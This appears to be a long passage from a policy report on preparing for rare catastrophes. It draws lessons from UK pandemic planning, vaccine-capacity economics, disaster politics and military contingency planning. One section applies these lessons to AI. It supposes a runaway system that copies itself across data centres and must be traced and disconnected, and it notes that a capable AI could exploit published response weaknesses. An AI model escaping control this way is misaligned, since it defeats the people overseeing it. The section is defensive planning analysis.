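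Because planners neglected knock-on effects, ministers had no analysis of lockdown, their most drastic measure. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. Lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. The Treasury had planned for financial crises but had no set of economic measures for a pandemic. A cheaper way to control the virus, such as testing and tracing, looks much more valuable when compared with the cost of a lockdown.

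The fourth flaw was that official guidance defined vulnerability mainly by age, illness and disability. This definition can overlook people who would lose pay by staying at home, which makes them less likely to isolate. Two experts who examined 12 exercises also found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs.

Hallett proposed connecting risk assessment with capability in both directions. Planners would list the capabilities they need to prevent a risk or respond to it, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities they have. A country that can test and trace millions of people faces a smaller pandemic risk from the same virus than one that can't. The old assessments scored how likely a disaster was and how much harm it would do, but not how far effort could reduce the harm, which the allocation formula calls tractability.

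### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said officials used the risk assessment to identify useful capabilities and relied on adapting them quickly to events. Developing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many people, she said, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

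Her concern about the workload was reasonable, since each scenario has to go through several departments. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when Covid-19 arrived, also thought it impossible to keep a specific response ready for every possibility, and recommended general capabilities instead. Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

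She replied that it was rational to plan for influenza and for a small outbreak like SARS, but not only for those. Some departments had described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event too far outside experience to foresee. She disagreed, because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even at pandemic scale. In 2018 the World Health Organization had added "Disease X", an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic, to its list of research priorities.

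The capacity argument fails mainly because officials needed only one more scenario to find the gap in testing, a respiratory virus other than influenza that spread as widely and had no drug or vaccine. The promise to adapt was also untested, since no exercise in any of the four nations had covered a pandemic of an emerging disease. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it.

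The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the planning knowing which virus had come. An official in 2016 with money for one more scenario might have chosen engineered smallpox or a resistant bacterium, and the inquiry would still be asking why planners had left out a coronavirus. Planners therefore have reason to choose scenarios that call for different capabilities, rather than trying to match the next event.

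### Less weight on likelihood

Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a range of milder and more severe scenarios for each kind of risk. For pandemics, she suggested starting with the characteristics of possible pathogens, including fatality rates from 0.01% to over 10%. Planners would work out the impact of each, then set out possible interventions with their likely effects and side effects. Ministers could then decide what was proportionate before an emergency.

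She also thought planners should give likelihood less weight. In this she followed the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment for the government in 2021. It concluded that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, because likelihood is hard to judge confidently across so many risks. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, argued that a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have a huge impact when it happens.

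The British case supports her advice on range more strongly than her advice on likelihood. A wider set of scenarios would probably have exposed the lack of mass testing, and the likelihood estimates do not seem to have caused that gap. Letwin's argument is open to Pascal's mugging, since it applies equally to a disaster with a one in a billion chance of happening. The academy's proposal is easier to defend as a way of ordering work among risks that are all reasonably plausible. If two risks are roughly as bad and nobody can say which is more likely, the one for which the country has no capability should come first.

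The UK Government (2025) agreed in January 2025 that planning should not rest on one reasonable worst case alone. Its guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios, and the government promised to make these variations more prominent in future assessments. But it kept a single "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for building response capabilities that serve in any emergency. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, an assessment based on how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is.

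Keeping the benchmark is defensible for some purposes, since one severe scenario can show how many hospital beds or protective suits a country might need, whatever the disease. It is a poor guide to which kinds of capability to build, and that was the problem before 2020. Britain had a benchmark of 820,000 deaths and planned seriously for handling the dead, but the benchmark did not lead it to build a mass testing system.

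### What has changed since

The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026. Planning is now based on how a disease spreads, whichever germ causes it. The strategy distinguishes five main routes: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. *Q&A Pandemic Preparedness*, from PAHO, the health agency for the Americas, explains the reasoning: diseases that spread by the same route call for many of the same systems, tools and skills. This is a good way to handle limited planning capacity, because five plans are few enough to prepare and together cover most of what a new disease could do. The respiratory plan, for example, has to work for influenza, a coronavirus and a previously unknown disease.

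The UK Government (2026) set goals for England to meet by 2030, including contact tracing and community testing that can expand quickly, and diagnostic tests for the whole population if necessary. These are commitments, and Britain does not yet have testing at population scale. The document is not itself a plan for responding to a pandemic. Health officials had drafted the respiratory plan first and were to adapt it to the other four routes during 2026.

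Officials tested the draft respiratory plan in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. According to ministers' statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), participants spent three days in September and October 2025 responding to the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The scenario involved neither influenza nor Covid-19, and because it started at emergence, participants had a chance to contain the disease, which they did not have in Cygnus. An exercise on recovery was to follow in 2026.

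Pegasus still used one disease, though ministers expect its lessons to apply to others. An early finding was that people, particularly in local services, needed more clarity about who decides what. The government promised the full report for winter 2026. Exercise Alice also produced sensible actions, so a better test of the report will be whether each action has an owner and a date.

### High scores and hard experience

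In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries. Both had some of the higher death rates among rich countries in the first year of Covid-19. By the end of 2020 Britain had recorded more than 70,000 deaths, South Korea about 900 and Taiwan seven.

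Two countries are too few to show that such scores are worthless. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations and to count deaths more fully, and both make their results look worse. The problem with Britain's score was that a country can gain points for having a strategy, whether or not that strategy would prevent any deaths. Hallett points out that if anyone had asked what Britain was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy, whose main aim was to manage casualties.

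After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast, so in January 2020 it could find and isolate infectious people quickly. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing rapidly, identified potentially exposed people within days, made them quarantine, and restricted international travel early. Officials in both places believed that the right infrastructure could halt a virus, a possibility British planners had ruled out at the start.

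South Korea and Taiwan also benefited from luck, because they too had prepared for their last outbreak and the next pandemic happened to be another coronavirus. Influenza usually passes from person to person faster than Covid-19 did in 2020, which gives contact tracers less time, so a severe influenza pandemic would probably have narrowed their advantage. Some advantage would have remained, since laboratories that can expand quickly are useful against almost any infection. Britain's assumption that influenza was unstoppable would have been harmful even if the next pandemic had been influenza, as forecast.

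### What carries over to AI

The hidden assumption about the response is the easiest of these mistakes to repeat with AI. A ministry might list a minor incident, in which a company notices a misbehaving system and switches it off, and a takeover that nobody can stop. Both may belong on the list, but the most useful case for planning lies between them. Suppose a system has copied itself into several data centres, and the authorities could still contain it by finding the copies and ordering the operators to disconnect them. Officials can work out from that case what they need to build. If they plan only for the extremes, preparation will seem either unnecessary or useless.

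Planning by the route a harm takes could also work for AI. Officials can't predict which model or attacker will cause an emergency, but many AI harms would travel through computer networks, and the power to trace and isolate affected machines would help against a criminal gang, a foreign state or a runaway system. Harms that travel through biological laboratories would need a different plan, much of which the health department already has to write. As with lockdowns, officials should work out the side effects in advance, since disconnecting a large cloud provider could take hospitals offline.

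The pandemic record is less help in estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. Three pandemics in a century give a crude estimate of a 3% chance each year, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count. Nor has any country been through a serious loss of control of AI and rebuilt its institutions afterwards, as South Korea did after MERS. Contact tracing had worked against SARS before anyone needed it for Covid-19, whereas any method for containing an escaped AI system would be largely untried. A ministry should therefore use more of its exercises to find out whether a measure works at all, and fewer to rehearse it.

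AI scenarios may also need more frequent review than pandemic ones. Hallett wants the government to reassess its emergency strategy at least every three years, which suits diseases whose routes of transmission hardly change. AI systems have gained major new abilities within months, so a three-year-old scenario may describe a danger that has already become routine.

Finally, Hallett had good reason to call for wide publication of exercise reports, as local councils did not learn until 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place. But unlike a virus, a hostile state or a criminal group could use a published list of weaknesses in the response to an AI attack, and so might a capable AI system. A government would do better to give the details to the hospitals, councils and data-centre operators that have to act on them, and publish only the agreed actions and whether it has completed them.

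## Paying for preparation that may never be used

A government that has chosen its severe cases well still has to pay for preparation every year, including years when nothing happens. Hallett accepts that politicians face competing demands on public money and may be tempted to deal with current problems instead of ones that may never arise. She argues that the cost of Covid-19 proves that preparation is worth paying for. A single disaster can't prove that, because any preparation looks worth its cost after a disaster. A better test compares the cost of preparing with the average loss over good and bad years.

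### What spare vaccine factories are worth

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) ran this test for vaccine factories in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They took the relative frequency of mild and severe epidemics from records since 1600, and used the past twenty years to estimate how often epidemics now arrive. By these estimates, a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year. They valued each death at $1.3 million and added lost output and schooling. The average loss was $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths.

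That average depends heavily on the very worst pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues capped severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, about 18 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Without the cap, the average loss rises to $1.5 trillion. Nordhaus warned about this kind of instability, and the exact figure deserves little weight because of it. The estimated gain from building the factories is much steadier, staying at $288 billion or more whichever single assumption the researchers changed.

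The programme they tested would add enough capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. That is about three courses for every person alive, because factories have to start work before regulators know which vaccines are effective, and in the model only 30% of the capacity would be making a successful vaccine at first. The capacity would cost $60 billion to build and $5 billion a year to maintain. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of approving a vaccine, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic before investing.

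| Capacity built in advance, courses a year | Up-front cost | Net gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | $30 billion | $303 billion |
| 24 billion | $60 billion | $504 billion |
| 45 billion | $113 billion | $705 billion |

Returns diminish, as a planner would expect from the allocation formula. The first $30 billion gains about $10 for each dollar, the next $30 billion about $7, and the last $53 billion about $4. The 24-billion-course programme would prevent only about 6% of the expected harm from the next serious pandemic, so the $712 billion in annual losses is the wrong number to justify it.

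The model's most doubtful assumption is that owners rent out the spare factories between pandemics and recover 70% of their cost. If nobody rented them, the gain would fall by roughly $105 billion, to about $400 billion.

A finance minister could accept all of this and still refuse to pay. Under the model's formula, a pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19 has about a 1.5% chance of starting each year. The chance of one within a five-year parliament is about 7%, and the chance of none in twenty years is nearly three in four. In that case, governments would have spent $160 billion over the twenty years, before any rental income, on factories that had never been used for their intended purpose.

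Private companies have even less reason to build these factories. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while an extra course of annual capacity in early 2021 was worth about $5,800 to society. Governments also have a reason to wait for one another to build, since a country with its own factories competes less for everyone else's supplies. But the lack of a treaty is a weak reason to wait, because Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil $15 billion.

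### What governments have paid

In 2021 an expert panel set up by the G20 group of large economies called for an extra $15 billion a year of international funding for pandemic preparedness. A year later the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated the funding gap at $10.5 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank opened in 2022 to help close the gap, had awarded $885 million in grants over its first two rounds by the end of 2024, less than a tenth of one year's gap.

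Vaccine capacity has shrunk in places. Factories made 580 million doses of mRNA Covid-19 vaccine a month at their peak, but Glennerster and colleagues reported in 2023 that companies were already closing some of those lines. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections. Even if he had been right about the existing vaccines, the projects were also a way to maintain a technology that factories can switch quickly from one disease to another.

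When world leaders discussed pandemic preparedness again in New York in September 2026, they stressed the need for sustained investment, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). The July draft of their declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The General Assembly adopted the declaration in October with only three votes against, according to Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026). Such declarations don't oblige anyone to pay. Donors announced several large pledges for global health during the week of the New York meeting, according to Cullinan's *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (2026), but general health pledges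 may do little for pandemic preparedness.

### Whether voters are to blame

The usual explanation for this record is that voters reward politicians for rescuing people but not for preventing the need for rescue. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which uses data on federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and presidential election results for more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

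Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Presidents had little electoral reason to prepare, and between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

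Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, was followed by 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, or about $49 million. Each dollar therefore saved a little over $7 in one cycle. After adding savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they reached about $15. Their published statistics imply a range of about $3 to $27, before any doubts about the method, though even $3 would have justified spending more. The $15 figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list may be worth less.

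It is less clear why voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to public work such as clearing debris. This suggests that people reward personal payments more readily than public protection such as levees.

Later researchers asked voters directly and got a different answer. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

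People may say this to a pollster and vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82% of state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75% of comparable referendums on all subjects. But only 11 referendums were on disaster prevention, so one more defeat would have reversed the comparison. Other surveys had similar results. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Bechtel and Mannino that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that state legislators typically assume the public cares more about relief.

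The two sets of findings are compatible because survey respondents were told what each governor had spent, while few voters in a real election know how much their president spent on levees. Voters seem to like prevention when they hear about it, but they rarely do. A minister who wants credit for preparing therefore has to make the work visible, which is easier with a flood wall or a public exercise than with a contract for spare laboratory time.

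### Masks and no-deal Brexit

The American mask stockpile ran down without anyone deciding to let it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, called the Strategic National Stockpile, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles. Its managers never replaced most of them. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, and the health department thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

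The managers did not replace the masks because hospitals could buy them from ordinary suppliers. They spent much of their budget, roughly $500 million to $600 million a year, on products that nobody else would buy, above all anthrax vaccine. Relying on ordinary suppliers works in a local emergency but fails in a pandemic, when every hospital in the world orders at once. Replacing the 85 million masks would have cost less than $85 million at pre-pandemic prices, so the saving was small, but the replacements would have met only about 2% of the need. A machine that could make 1.5 million masks a day, or more than 500 million a year, would have been a better purchase. The government paid for its design in 2015 and the manufacturer delivered the design in 2018, but the government never bought the machine.

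From 2018, the British government's pandemic preparations competed with the need to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, which had a deadline and could have interrupted supplies of food and medicine within months. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2021 that the secretariat responsible for civil emergencies had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to no-deal planning. The board overseeing readiness for pandemic influenza did not meet for about a year. By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus.

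Moving those staff was defensible at the time. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, and a chaotic exit was far more likely. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal planning, later argued that the work had made departments better prepared for Covid-19. He was probably right about medicine supplies and crisis staffing, but no-deal planning gave nobody a reason to expand testing laboratories. The weakness was that officials paused the pandemic work without a firm date for resuming it or a list of tasks that could not wait. A ministry that lends four of its twelve officials to another crisis could write both down in an afternoon.

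### Two vaccination campaigns that look like overreactions

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that about 230 men had been infected. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided about $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

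Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 extra cases. The pandemic never came, and the government paid roughly $90 million in compensation.

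Buying the vaccine was a reasonable bet. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed about 100,000 Americans. If there was a 2% chance of another like it, and a vaccine could halve the deaths, the purchase would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at $135,000 each. Injecting it in October was a separate decision, because by then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed and nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the health department in 1978, criticised officials for treating manufacture and use as one decision and for not settling in advance what evidence would make them stop.

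David Sencer, who ran the federal disease-control agency, argued that a stockpiled vaccine might reach people too late, because influenza can cross a country in weeks. The pace of the campaign supports him, since it vaccinated only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks. His argument was strong in March but weakened with each month that passed without a case. If the plan had included a review date, officials would have noticed the change.

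Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2009, when a new influenza virus spread worldwide and proved mild for most people. Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be, and many assumed that everyone would need two doses, but one was enough for most adults. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and vaccinated fewer than six million people. In the United States, about 40 million doses worth $260 million expired unused. Britain recorded 457 deaths and spent about £1.2 billion on its whole response.

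These were mostly good bets that lost. The wasted $260 million was a modest insurance premium for a country that would have lost far more in a severe pandemic. The United States bought too much vaccine and also received it too late, since infections peaked in late October, before most of the doses had arrived. Dame Deirdre Hine judged the British response "proportionate and effective" but found a fault in the purchasing. One of Britain's two main vaccine contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate to cancel doses it no longer wanted.

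The damage to trust may have done more harm than the surplus. In France, the share of survey respondents unfavourable to vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Seasonal influenza vaccination among older and vulnerable people fell from 60% in the winter of 2009 to 52% a year later, and to 46% by 2014. Over-ordering can't explain all of this, since the French campaign also bypassed family doctors and critics accused officials of being too close to drug companies. In Sweden and Finland, one of the vaccines raised the risk of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. There is less evidence about the 1976 campaign, though American commentators were still citing it as a warning when the 2009 campaign began.

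Both episodes support preparing a response early and deciding separately when to use it. It would cost little for an AI ministry to draft emergency powers and agree with operators on how to disconnect a data centre. Disconnecting one on weak evidence would cost much more, and operators might hesitate the next time the ministry asked.

### Ways to protect the money

The Netherlands has one of the strongest funding arrangements. A flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953. Since 2013, a fund that the law reserves for flood protection and water supply has paid out more than €1 billion a year. A commissioner proposes the programme each year and reports progress to parliament. The fund has survived several changes of government. But much of the country lies below sea level and the public knows what the dikes are for, while no AI programme can rely on a similar public memory of disaster.

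Legal protection is weaker where the danger is less familiar. A dedicated fund protects preparation from an ordinary budget squeeze, but not from a government that wants to abolish it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a public health fund and promised it $15 billion over ten years, but two years later Congress took $6.25 billion of it, largely to pay doctors who treated older patients. Another American scheme tied prevention to disaster relief, which voters reward and Congress rarely refuses to fund. From 2018, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could set aside up to 6% of its disaster grants for projects that reduce future damage. The agency announced in 2025 that it was ending the programme, and a group of states sued.

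Under an advance purchase agreement, a government signs a contract before the emergency, which gives it a place in the queue and gives the manufacturer a guaranteed buyer. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues recommend paying for results in this way when a government can specify the product it needs but doesn't know who is best placed to develop it. The company then bears the risk that development fails, and the government bears the risk that it will no longer want the product. Britain's agreements gave it early access to vaccine in 2009, as intended, but the missing break clause left it with more risk than necessary.

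Glennerster and colleagues would rather governments paid for factory capacity than for a number of doses. A contract for doses can push other countries down the queue and gives a company little reason to hurry. In 2023 the European Union agreed to pay manufacturers up to about €160 million a year to keep factories able to make 325 million doses annually, or about 50 cents a dose each year. At that price, reserving two doses for each of the model's 24 billion courses would cost around €24 billion a year, almost five times the model's estimate for upkeep, and most of the $504 billion gain would disappear. The comparison is rough, since a bulk buyer might pay less, but it suggests that a government should get real quotations before relying on the model.

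Independent reporting costs much less and has a mixed record. In September 2019, a monitoring board convened by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. When Covid-19 appeared three months later, governments had done little in response. Reports seem to help most when someone has to answer them. Hallett recommended a permanent statutory body to assess Britain's readiness and report on it, but in its January 2025 reply the government did not commit to creating one. The Dutch commissioner has an advantage over both bodies because the commissioner's reports are tied to a budget.

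The remedy that relies least on political goodwill is capacity that does useful work every day and can expand in an emergency. From 2012, the US government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. When it was needed in 2021, workers contaminated Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine with material from another vaccine, and the company had to discard millions of doses. Glennerster and colleagues suggest encouraging the owners of reserved factories to make other vaccines in them, which keeps the equipment working and shows whether the staff can run it. Britain has since tried this with Moderna. The company's new plant in Oxfordshire can make up to 100 million doses a year in normal times and 250 million in a pandemic, though no pandemic has tested it yet.

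Capacity in daily use can help in an emergency only if its ordinary work can stop. During the Covid-19 pandemic, very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines, because children still needed theirs. The ministry with twelve officials could train its fraud team to trace a runaway AI system, and the team would stay funded because the public wants fraud dealt with. But a severe AI emergency might also bring a wave of fraud, so the ministry would need to decide beforehand which cases the team would drop.

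## How defence planners combine likely and dangerous cases

Armed forces also have to decide what work to drop in an emergency, and they do so in advance more routinely than most civilian ministries. A commander with a fixed force divides it between preparing for what the enemy will probably do and preparing for what would do the most harm. The defence ministry decides years earlier how many wars that force should be large enough to fight.

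### The enemy's likely move and its dangerous one

Under American joint doctrine, the common guidance of the US armed services, intelligence staffs think through the enemy's options before commanders choose their own. Following *JP 2-01.3*, the manual for this work, they identify the enemy's objectives, list all the ways it could pursue them, rank these, and develop each in as much detail as time allows. At a minimum, they develop the most likely course of action and the most dangerous one, which would do the most damage to the commander's mission. They list an option only if the enemy has the troops, time and supplies to carry it out. This test excludes invented disasters that can dominate a budget formula, but it works only if the staff know what the enemy has.

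*Joint Planning* (2017), from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a seven-step planning process. In the fourth step, staff officers wargame each of their possible plans against the enemy's moves. Planners have three standard ways to repair a plan that beats the likely move but fails against the dangerous one. A branch is an alternative version of the plan, prepared for a change in circumstances that planners foresaw. A sequel is the next operation, which depends on whether the current one succeeds, stalls or fails. A reserve is a force that the commander holds back without a fixed task, so it can also deal with a danger that nobody foresaw.

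The practice predates the current manuals. In early December 1944, General George Patton's Third Army was preparing to attack east into Germany's Saar region. To its north, in the Ardennes forest, a few tired or untested American divisions held about 80 miles of front. General Omar Bradley had accepted that risk to concentrate troops elsewhere, and most Allied intelligence officers thought the Germans were too weak for a large offensive. On 9 December, Patton's intelligence chief, Oscar Koch, told him that German divisions were gathering opposite the weak sector and could attack it. Patton kept his own offensive as the main plan and had his staff start outlining plans for a turn north.

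The Germans attacked on 16 December. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, sent in his reserve, two airborne divisions resting in France. One of them held the road junction at Bastogne. At a meeting in Verdun on 19 December, Patton said he could attack north with three divisions in three days. His staff had prepared three versions of the move, and he chose one by telephoning a code word. Third Army attacked on 22 December and reached Bastogne four days later.

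The branch plan took up some of a few staff officers' time for about ten days and took nothing from the main attack. Such a plan is worthwhile for any planner whose likely and dangerous cases need the same forces. But it only made the response faster. It did not help the divisions in the German army's path, and about 19,000 Americans died in the battle.

### Four depths of plan

Under the 2017 doctrine, contingency plans are branches and sequels of campaign plans, which organise a command's everyday work outside combat. In this report's terms, the campaign plan covers the base case and the contingency plans cover the tails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have commanders check whether everyday activity has changed the assumptions behind the contingency plans.

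No headquarters could write a complete plan for every contingency, so the doctrine sets four levels of detail.

| Level | Product | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several possible responses and a recommendation |
| 2 | Base plan | One chosen response, the main forces, and a rough timetable |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened plan that staff would have to expand before use |
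| 4 | Operation plan | Every annex, and a schedule for moving each unit |

The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a digest of the doctrine, notes that staff must adapt any contingency plan to the conditions when they carry it out. The extra detail in a level 4 plan is therefore most useful where delay would be fatal and the danger is specific enough to plan against.

The ministry with twelve officials could ration its planning this way. Suppose a full plan takes 200 working days, a concept plan 60, a base plan 20 and an estimate 5. One full plan, two concept plans, four base plans and ten estimates would cover 17 scenarios in 450 days, about a sixth of the ministry's year. Full plans for all 17 would take 3,400 days, more than the whole ministry has in a year. An estimate contains little detail, but five days is enough to find out which agency is responsible for a scenario.

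### How many wars to pay for

Defence ministries use a force-sizing standard, a set of tasks that the armed forces must be able to carry out at the same time. In its Bottom-Up Review of 1993, the Pentagon chose two major regional conflicts at once. Its test cases were an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea. Planners estimated that one such war would take four or five army divisions, ten air force fighter wings, and four or five aircraft carriers. The Pentagon adopted roughly double the army and air force figures, with ten active divisions and twenty fighter wings. It kept eleven active carriers and one in reserve, more than two wars required, because the navy also needed them for routine patrols.

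*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the standard lasted despite heavy criticism because it let the country fight one war without being defenceless elsewhere. The United States later fought two wars at once, in Iraq and Afghanistan, but both became long campaigns against insurgents, which the 1993 test cases had not covered.

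By 2018 the likely opponents were stronger. The National Defense Strategy of that year sized the force to defeat one major power, in effect China or Russia, while deterring others from taking advantage. The Biden administration kept that approach in 2022. One war against China could demand as much as two against Iraq and North Korea, so planning for one war instead of two did not in itself mean a smaller force.

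The weakness of a one-war force is that wars don't start independently. Suppose that two rivals each have a 3% chance of starting a war in any year, and that a war lasts two years. If the two decisions are unrelated, the chance that the second rival attacks during the first war is about 6%. If the first war ties up the forces that were deterring the second rival, its yearly chance might rise to 15%, and the chance of an overlap would then be about 28%. (The figures are invented.)

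The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), eight members whom congressional leaders appointed to review the 2022 strategy, argued unanimously that a conflict anywhere could become a war in several theatres because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now help one another. The commissioners proposed a force large enough to protect the homeland, lead the effort to deter China, lead NATO's defence against Russia, and help Middle Eastern partners against Iran, all at the same time. They did not want to return to the old two-war standard, since the Pentagon had designed it for weaker opponents. They accepted that their proposal would take a larger force and more money, and pointed out that defence spending during the Cold War had ranged from 4.9% to 16.9% of national output.

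The Trump administration gave a different answer in January 2026. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* acknowledges a "simultaneity problem" and relies mainly on allies to solve it. American forces would concentrate on the homeland and China, while European countries took the lead against Russia. The strategy argues that allies can afford this because NATO's other members have a combined economy of $26 trillion, against Russia's $2 trillion. CSIS points out that the published document contains no figures for the size of the force and does not explain why a strategy that gives so many missions to allies needs a larger budget.

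A test came within months, when the United States went to war with Iran. In *Simultaneity*, written during the war, Montgomery reports that it had taken three carrier groups, essentially every carrier available for deployment, when planners wanted carriers in the Pacific to deter an attack on Taiwan. The acting navy secretary confirmed that the war had delayed arms deliveries to Taiwan because American forces needed the munitions. European countries are spending more on defence, but Montgomery estimates that new spending takes five to ten years to produce usable forces.

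This exposes a gap in the allocation formula, which gives a general-purpose measure the weight of every scenario in which it helps but assumes that only one scenario happens at a time. A missile that could deter China or hit Iran counts towards both, but the military can fire it only once. The ministry's emergency team would have the same problem if an engineered outbreak and a cyberattack came in the same week, and an attacker might deliberately time one to coincide with the other.

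Analysts disagree mainly about what the country can afford. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) calls for a force able to fight two major regional wars, but judges the present one underprepared for a single war in the Indo-Pacific. Hoffman's *The Next National Defense Strategy* (2025) opposes a return to the two-war standard, partly because American commitments already exceed what the nation seems willing to spend. Montgomery's position falls between these two and is the most persuasive. He argues that a country can deter a second war without being able to win two at once, as long as it has enough force to make the second attack not worth the risk. He would start with large stocks of munitions, some of them already in the region where a second war might begin.

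### Testing the assumptions in a plan

The 2026 strategy depends on the assumption that allies can handle a second war. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for finding and protecting such assumptions. Planners start with an existing plan and look for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to events. The table applies Dewar's five steps to his everyday example, a dinner date on a restaurant patio, and to the American strategy.

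| Step | Dinner on the patio | Leaving a second war to allies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | The guest is free, the patio has a table, the car works, the evening is dry | Allies have the money, troops, munitions and will to fight |
| 2. Pick those that are load-bearing and vulnerable | Dry weather | Allied forces are ready before a second war starts |
| 3. Set signposts, which warn that an assumption is failing | A forecast of rain that morning | An ally misses the date for fielding a new brigade |
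| 4. Take shaping actions, which help an assumption hold | Phone ahead to reserve the table | Agree spending targets and plan jointly |
| 5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure | Ask a neighbour about borrowing a car | Store air-defence missiles in eastern Europe |

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. A shaping action makes the plan more likely to work, like repairing an unreliable car before the dinner. A hedging action helps only if the plan fails, like arranging to borrow the neighbour's car. Dewar finds that planners think of shaping actions more easily. The 2026 strategy seems to support his finding, since it has plenty on persuading allies to spend more and little on what happens if they are not ready.

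Montgomery wants further withdrawals from Europe to wait until allies have reached agreed levels of capability. This condition would be a stronger safeguard than Dewar's signposts because withdrawals would stop without anyone having to notice a warning.

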